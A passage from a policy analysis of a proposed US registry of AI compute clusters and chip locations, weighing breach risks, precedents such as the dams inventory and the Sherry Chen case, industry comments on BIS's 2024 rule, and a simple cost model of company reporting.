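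Classification also slows sharing. An American official who wants to show a Secret record to Malaysian customs needs authority to release it to Malaysia, and the customs officer at the port probably has no clearance that the United States recognizes. State regulators have the same difficulty with federal secrets. An approved answer could be unclassified even if the full record is not. For example, BIS could tell the customs officer to hold a shipment without explaining how it knows the buyer is a front.

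The public also loses a way to find out whether the registry works. If BIS overlooked 20,000 smuggled chips or was lenient with a favored company, reporters couldn't request the records that might reveal it. Congressional committees and inspectors general could still provide some oversight because they can read classified files. But OPM's inspector general reported weaknesses for years before the breach without getting them fixed, which suggests that oversight inside the government isn't always enough.

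### The dams inventory as a test

The Army Corps of Engineers has already reversed some of its secrecy about the National Inventory of Dams.

| Information | Earlier access | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height, width, owner, county and other basic facts | Public | About 63 such fields were public by 2012 |
| Hazard and condition ratings | Restricted after 2001 | Public for more than a quarter of dams from late 2021 |
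| Flood maps for the Corps's own dams | Emergency managers and federal agencies, under nondisclosure agreements | New policy in October 2020, maps online from late 2021 |

An inundation map shows which areas would flood if a dam failed. The new policy let the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers publish its maps while safeguarding sensitive information, according to DredgeWire's *USACE Publishes Policy Update for Inundation Maps* (2021). FEMA, the federal disaster agency, noted that the updated website would at first share maps only for the Corps's dams. The site also reserved a second layer of data for authorized users, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Key National Dam Database Gets Major Upgrade*.

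In *9/11-era security measures and climate change put thousands at risk from dams* (Lieb, 2024), a Corps spokesman said the agency published the maps because it had determined that releasing them "is more beneficial to the public than any risk of misuse." The decision came eight years after an unauthorized user reached restricted fields in the inventory.

Other agencies disagreed. Nearly two thirds of the 18 federal bodies that own or oversee dams gave the inventory no condition ratings, according to The Independent's *Condition of some US dams kept secret in national database* (2022). Some had not updated their data, while others cited terrorism. The Bureau of Reclamation, which oversees 430 dams in the western states, used an exemption for law enforcement records to refuse a request for their ratings. It said disclosure would "allow targeted attacks of critical infrastructure."

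The secrecy had measurable costs. FEMA's best discount on flood insurance requires a community to map the homes that a dam failure would endanger and warn the people who live there. Sacramento County missed the discount because the Bureau of Reclamation restricted information about Folsom Dam, about 25 miles upstream of the city of Sacramento. Such a discount could save a homeowner about $100 a year, and a city several million dollars. In nearby Roseville, a consultant was presenting flood maps paid for by FEMA, another federal agency, at a public meeting when a Reclamation official interrupted and told him to stop.

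Roseville's public maps combine the flood zones of several dams without showing which dam would flood which house. Residents learn that they are in danger, but an attacker can't easily tell which dam would do the most damage. A registry could similarly give state regulators the number of large clusters in their state without revealing which company uses each one.

The Associated Press also found problems that the federal inventory did not show. It combined the inventory with state records and counted more than 2,200 high-hazard dams (those whose failure could kill people) in poor or unsatisfactory condition. The count was incomplete because the condition of at least 4,600 others was unknown.

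The public has a stronger claim to dam data than to most registry fields. Someone living below a dam can use the data to buy insurance or plan an escape route. People near a data center may want to know how much water and power it uses, but they have little use for its training schedule or alarm list. The dam inventory still supports deciding field by field what to classify, and reviewing those decisions. The Corps took about 20 years to make its dam condition ratings public. A spy could use a training schedule for only a few weeks, so its classification should expire much sooner.

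### The prosecution of Sherry Chen

Sherry Chen, also known as Xiafen Chen, forecast floods on the Ohio River for the National Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department. Her case shows what can happen when an agency is careless about access and then treats that access as a crime. The main account is *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), a decision by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

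On a family visit to Beijing in 2012, Chen met a former classmate, Jiao Yong, who had become China's vice minister for water resources. He asked how American governments shared the cost of repairing dams and about the country's total water volume. Back in Ohio, she looked for answers on the dams inventory website and noticed a password-protected section, which she thought might contain something useful for her flood model.

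A colleague gave Chen the office's shared login, which he kept in a binder so that anyone could use it if a dam broke. She spent 11 minutes in the restricted section with him and another 16 minutes alone a few days later. She downloaded a file on Ohio dams, which were part of her flood model. Chen sent Jiao only public information and told him that the database was restricted to government users.

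She also telephoned an Army Corps official to ask about dams and mentioned that Chinese colleagues had asked for the information. The official reasonably alerted a security officer, since a foreign official had asked a federal employee for information about American infrastructure. But investigators later got evidence that explained her use of the database when they interviewed the colleague about the shared password and why she needed the database for work. They left the interview out of the agency's file as immaterial, which the judge called "both puzzling and unfortunate."

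In October 2014 a grand jury indicted Chen on two counts of unauthorized access and two of lying to federal agents. She faced up to 25 years in prison and $1 million in fines, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, but the Commerce Department fired her a year later. The colleague who had emailed her the password received a letter of reprimand.

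In 2018 the judge replaced the dismissal with a 15-day suspension. She upheld only one charge, that in 2013 Chen had promised a former coworker not to tell anyone she was sending him data from her flood model. That charge did not involve dams or China. The department appealed and put Chen on indefinite leave. Chen settled in late 2022 for compensation worth about $1.8 million, according to the ACLU's *Sherry Chen v. United States*, and in January 2023 the board dismissed the appeal as settled.

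Individual accounts would have made both the office's practice and Chen's purpose clearer. If the inventory had required each user to log in separately and give a reason, the first investigator could have seen that a flood forecaster had looked up dams on the river she was modeling. Shared passwords for a registry would make a real spy hard to identify, and could make innocent employees afraid to use records they need. Classifying the registry as secret would not solve this by itself, and because the penalties would be heavier, mistakes about who was entitled to see what could do more harm.

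### Governments that exchange their site lists

Some rivals tell each other where their most important facilities are. India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January. Each government accepts disclosing the locations because the other has promised not to strike them. They have kept up the exchange despite several armed conflicts.

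New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, required more detailed disclosures. Twice a year, each side gave the other updated figures on its missiles, launchers and bombers, including where they were based. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, like a chip's serial number, that inspectors could check on site. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which shows that such an exchange can stop when relations get worse, but what each side has already learned about fixed sites remains useful.

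These treaties weaken the claim that a list of sites must always stay secret from an adversary, but theft can still do harm. In an exchange, each government chooses what to reveal and gets something in return, such as inspections, while a thief gives nothing back and takes whatever is in the file, perhaps including how the sites are guarded. An exchange also doesn't require full publication, since the United States and Russia could share detailed lists with each other while keeping much of them from the public.

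### Deterrence through visibility

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give another reason to let rivals see some information. They worry about a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first country to build it might dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They argue that a rival would have good reason to sabotage such a project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by attacking its data centers. If every government expects this response, none gains much by racing.

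"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' bids for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence depends on visibility, because a government can't deter a project it doesn't know about, and may attack a harmless one if it misjudges its purpose. The paper therefore favors more transparency between rivals, including inspections. A registry's cluster sizes and planned training runs would be relevant to that transparency, while its descriptions of security measures would mostly help saboteurs.

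However, a registry might not show what a rival most needs to know. It records hardware and planned training runs, but a developer could make a dangerous advance through better algorithms without new chips. An unusually large run could also look like the start of a bid for superintelligence when it is only the next commercial model. The rival would have days or weeks to decide whether to attack, and a false alarm could start a war.

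The threat may also be weaker than its nuclear equivalent. No country can expect to recover quickly from a nuclear attack, but an AI developer whose data center goes offline can restore its model from a backup and continue elsewhere. Governments that take the threat of sabotage seriously also have a reason to hide their clusters, spread them out or put them underground, which would undermine the deterrence by making the clusters harder to see. Supporters can reply that today's largest sites are difficult to hide, but this is less true of many small sites linked by fast cables.

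Even if the argument is right, it supports a deliberate exchange of information rather than a poorly guarded registry. If China stole the American registry, it would learn about American clusters without the United States learning anything new about Chinese ones. China also could not be sure that the stolen entries were true, since American officials who discovered the theft might plant false ones. Under an agreement, both sides could send inspectors to verify the entries, and each could leave out its guard schedules and alarms.

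## Fear of breaches and companies' willingness to report

A registry is only as complete as the reports companies send in. A company that expects hackers to read its filings may answer vaguely or not file at all. The government would then take on the risk of storing sensitive records without getting an accurate picture of computing power. Companies have asked for safeguards, but there is little evidence on how many would withhold information without them.

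### The comments on the 2024 draft

BIS asked the public how it should collect and store companies' reports, with comments due by October 11, 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, gave the most detailed answer on security. SIIA (2024) wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated environment, restrict exfiltration and collect only what national defense required. It also objected to the use of email. Some senders encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second message, but a hacker with access to the mailbox can read both messages and open the attachment.

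SIIA suggested that BIS might copy the security of a web portal that CISA runs for software makers. Less than nine months earlier, an intruder had got into CSAT, another of CISA's online systems. SIIA also mentioned "recent breaches affecting government-held information" but did not name any.

CCIA, another technology trade group, made similar requests in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024). It asked BIS to publish its security rules, minimize the data it collects and find a safer method than email, and said this would build trust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American business in general, wrote two sentences on security, asking that the reports be kept confidential, secure and exempt from freedom of information requests.

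All three groups raised freedom of information laws. An exemption from these laws keeps filings away from competitors and journalists but does not stop hackers, so at least part of the industry's worry seems to be about competitors rather than spies.

The three groups wrote more about workload. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. All three called this too low, though none gave its own figure. They all wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. None opposed reporting in principle or said its members would refuse.

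The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worries about losing control of advanced AI, supported the draft. MIRI (2024) proposed sorting the reports into tiers of confidentiality, with security measures and the locations of model weights probably in the highest. It warned that a leak from BIS would endanger data centers, but said that the sensitivity of the information should not be used to justify weak reporting.

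MIRI also wanted BIS to ask where operators can shut a cluster down, what the steps are and who can order it. It cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. Officials might need those answers in an emergency, but the same answers would be very useful to a saboteur.

Other supporters of reporting said less about storage. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. He called for a registry of large American clusters and their individual chips, but none of his five main recommendations concerned how BIS would protect it. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called for BIS to share safety and security information with other bodies, which would create more copies of that information.

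Palisade Research, which also wanted more reporting, suggested letting AI company employees send concerns to the same email address that would receive the companies' own notices. Anyone who broke into that mailbox could have learned which employees were informing on their employers.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, saw value in collecting the data but thought computing power was a poor measure of risk. Only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the draft rule, partly because it saw a threat to proprietary business information. Its sister organization, Americans for Prosperity (2025), later praised the revocation of the executive order behind the rule, mainly because it thought the order hurt competitiveness and abused emergency powers.

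At least four of these nine comments asked BIS to protect the stored reports, and one opposed reporting. The nine are only part of the docket, so the count is only a rough guide to opinion. A company that intended to hide something would also be unlikely to say so in a public comment.

### The dispute over chip location

The argument about security continued when Congress took up the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking system would immediately become a cybersecurity vulnerability. Hoefer, a government relations strategist, expected attackers to fake or manipulate the signals and feared that the system would reveal sensitive sites, but offered no measurements.

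A hacker might attack a chip's tracking feature or steal the list of locations it produces. Hoefer also says smugglers could easily fake or disable the tracking signals. If so, a stolen list would be accurate for honest companies but wrong for the smugglers regulators want to track.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, objecting to untested and costly features that could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies" (SIA 2026). Its statement does not mention the theft of location data. Transformer describes a similar worry at Nvidia, that overseas customers might distrust chips that report their location. Those customers would fear the American government more than a hacker, so better storage at BIS would not reassure them.

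Supporters reply that the data would reveal little. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a signal-based check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. Chip operators already record each chip's temperature and power use, and power use could reveal training schedules. The location check looks modest by comparison, but operators already hold data a spy would want.

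The Center for AI Safety adds that the location data would stay with companies unless they had diversion or tampering to report. The bill's later wording does not guarantee this. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version offered for the defense bill in June, kept the option of a government registry of exported chips. It would also let the Commerce Department require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information.

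The clause that permits the registry sets no rules for storing its data. Elsewhere, the amendment directs the department to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but that instruction applies to later improvements to the tracking mechanisms. The department would also have to ask the public how companies should share information securely. It could write good storage rules, but the amendment would not require it to.

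*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that six companies that track sensitive shipments wrote to congressional leaders in favor of the bill. They said verification would lead to more sales and faster export approvals. They would presumably gain business from a tracking requirement, while chip makers would bear much of its cost.

In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster reported that Nvidia had privately called the measures feasible, although, according to Newsroom America, the company never put this in writing. His account weakens the industry's case. The Center for AI Safety also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop." If Foster is right, the industry's public position was more pessimistic than Nvidia's engineering view. But a company that can track its chips may still be right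 to worry that someone will steal the tracking data.

Lobbying may already have lengthened the bill's deadlines. According to Transformer, the original version gave 180 days for implementation, while Huizenga's text allows a year. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the change but gives no direct evidence.

### When withholding pays

A simple model shows how fear of a breach could affect a company's decision. A company that cares only about money files a full report when

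detection chance × penalty > reporting cost + added breach chance × loss

The detection chance is the chance that the regulator catches a company that doesn't report. The added breach chance covers only the extra risk from giving the government the information, since a thief might steal it from the company anyway.

Suppose a company that doesn't report has a 20 percent chance of a $10 million penalty, which makes its expected penalty $2 million. Reporting costs $100,000, roughly BIS's figure of 333 hours at $300 an hour. A breach would cost the company $20 million.

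- With a 5 percent added breach chance, reporting costs $0.1 million + 5% × $20 million = $1.1 million, so the company reports.
- With a 10 percent chance, it costs $0.1 million + 10% × $20 million = $2.1 million, so the company withholds.

The company changes its mind at

($2 million − $0.1 million) ÷ $20 million = 9.5 percent

All these figures except the hours are invented, and the penalty matters a great deal. Under the Defense Production Act, the maximum fine for willfully refusing to answer is $10,000. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the expected fine is $2,000, far less than the cost of preparing the report, even if BIS had no risk of a breach. The 2024 draft would therefore have relied on the threat of prison, companies' concern for their reputations and their general habit of obeying the law.

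Under Huizenga's text, violations count as breaches of the main export control law, and the civil fine can be twice the value of the transaction. A $5 million sale, or 125 chips at $40,000 each, could therefore lead to a $10 million fine. This makes the model's $10 million penalty realistic for a chip registry, but not for the 2024 reports.

Companies also have a third choice, to file a vague report. Suppose this would limit a company's loss in a breach to $5 million, with a 5 percent chance that the regulator notices and imposes the full penalty.

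| Choice | Expected cost at 5% added breach chance | Expected cost at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full report | $1.1 million | $2.1 million |
| Vague report | $0.85 million | $1.1 million |
| No report | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |

The vague report costs the company least in both cases, so a regulator should probably expect vague reports more often than missing ones. The text in the Federal Register (2024) would have let BIS send back incomplete filings and ask further questions. If this raised the chance of catching a vague report to 20 percent, the vague report would cost $2.35 million at the lower breach risk, and the company would file in full. At the higher breach risk, it would cost $2.6 million, and the company would file nothing. Stricter checking therefore leads to full reports only if companies also think their reports are reasonably safe.

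Companies with the most valuable secrets would be the first to withhold information, because a breach would hurt them most. Smugglers would withhold information or lie however well BIS protected the data, because an honest report would end their business.

### Evidence on underreporting

Survey researchers have tested promises of confidentiality by varying the promise between groups of people. In 1995 Eleanor Singer and two colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that stronger promises improved responses to sensitive questions but otherwise made little difference. Singer had earlier found signs that a long, elaborate promise can put people off, perhaps because it makes the questions seem more threatening. Most of these surveys asked the public to answer voluntarily, so the size of the effect may be different for a company with lawyers and a legal duty to respond.

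An FBI operation produced an unusually good measurement of how many companies and other victims do not report cyberattacks. The FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' files and demanded ransom, and could compare the group's victims with the reports police had received. In January 2023 the FBI's director said that only about 20 percent of the victims had told law enforcement. Underreporting can therefore be severe, but the reasons are not clear from this figure. Some victims may have feared a leak, while others may have worried about bad publicity, seen no benefit in calling the police or wanted to pay quickly.

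A second measurement comes from the European data center database, which has a 36 percent reporting rate. Confidentiality was evidently not enough to get most operators to report, but nobody knows whether the rate would have been lower without it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a much stronger claim about voluntary sharing. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits and disclosure requests when they share information about cyber threats. According to the Chamber's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the law was set to expire in December, and without it the country's cyber defenders "could go dark." The letter gives no figures, but the law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so researchers could compare how much companies shared before, during and after that gap. Even a large drop in sharing during the gap would show the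 effect of legal protection rather than of fear that hackers would steal the information.

The breach of the chemical plant database cannot show whether breaches discourage reporting, because the reporting program had ended six months before the intruder arrived. It would otherwise seem a better test, since the plants had described their own weak points to the government. If Congress revives the program, CISA could compare new filings with old ones to see whether plants have become less forthcoming about their security.

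Promises of confidentiality can affect what people disclose, and underreporting is common even without a government breach. There seems to be no good public measurement of whether a breach at an agency makes companies report less to it. The trade groups' requests are evidence of what companies want, but the claim that companies would otherwise stop reporting is a prediction.

### Remedies that could build trust

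The table compares some possible remedies under the model. It starts from the same invented figures and shows the highest added chance of a breach at which a company would still choose to report fully rather than not at all.

| Change | Assumed effect | Company reports up to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 9.5% |
| Fewer reports | Reporting cost falls by half | 9.75% |
| Fast breach notice | Loss falls by a quarter | 12.7% |
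| Government compensation | Company bears half the loss | 19% |
| Less sensitive questions | Loss falls by half | 19% |
| Better detection | Detection chance doubles to 40% | 19.5% |

Halving the paperwork, which is close to what the trade groups wanted most, hardly affects the result. It would matter more if BIS had badly underestimated the work. For example, if reporting cost $0.5 million, halving that cost would raise the limit from 7.5 to 8.75 percent. Asking less sensitive questions has as much effect as compensation and also reduces the harm to everyone else.

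Compensating companies for a breach is hard because they would have to prove what they lost. If a rival releases a similar model six months later, nobody may be able to say whether the rival used the stolen training plans. The government settled a lawsuit over the OPM breach for $63 million in 2022, or less than $3 for each person whose investigation file the hackers took. The privacy law behind such claims protects individuals, so Congress would have to write a separate rule for companies. A fixed payment for each exposed filing would remove the need to prove losses, but it would probably be too small for a leading AI developer and too generous for a company with few secrets.

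Limits on how agencies reuse reports address companies' fear of the government itself. A company may worry that a report it files for defense planning will end up in a tax audit or an antitrust case. For the 2024 reports, Congress could have banned such uses and required BIS to log every transfer to another agency. That would have conflicted with IAPS's proposal for wider sharing, although BIS could still have passed on urgent safety warnings without the full filings. The government can't promise to keep a chip registry's records out of export enforcement, which is the registry's purpose, but it could promise not to use them for anything else.

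Requiring a registry to notify companies of breaches is cheaper and easier to write into law. CISA took 146 days to write to the chemical companies, but the law could require a registry to warn every affected company within, say, 72 hours of discovering an intrusion. The duty should apply even if investigators have not proved that anyone copied the records. Otherwise, an agency whose logs were too poor to show copying could stay silent. A warning helps most when the exposed details are passwords, guard schedules and training dates, which a company can change. It helps little when the exposed detail is the location of a finished building, and the registry cannot send it until someone notices the intrusion.

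An independent security test before collection begins seems the most useful of these measures for a new registry. Outside testers could fill the system with invented filings, then try to steal them through the portal, a contractor's account and an ordinary employee's computer. If they succeeded, BIS would have to fix the problem before companies sent real filings. The government could publish a short summary of the result, which would help companies estimate the risk better than a general promise of confidentiality would.

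The test should have legal force because a critical report is not enough. OPM kept collecting files for years while its auditors reported weaknesses. Congress could make companies' duty to report start only when the system passes, and require BIS to stop collecting if it later fails a repeat test. An agency that wanted the data would then have a strong reason to secure it. Opponents of the registry might try to make the test impossible to pass, so the standard would have to be fixed in advance.

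Tests would have to continue after the registry opened, especially when BIS changed suppliers or gave a new group of users access. A registry that passed one test could still be breached later. The intruder at CSAT used flaws that had only just become known, and a test the previous summer might well have missed them.

The Chip Security Act would leave some time for a first test, because Huizenga's text gives the department up to a year to put its requirements into effect. But the bill leaves the explicit analysis of whether tracking methods create new vulnerabilities to a later assessment, due within two years. The department could do that analysis earlier and test any planned database at the same time, before exporters had to submit any chip locations.
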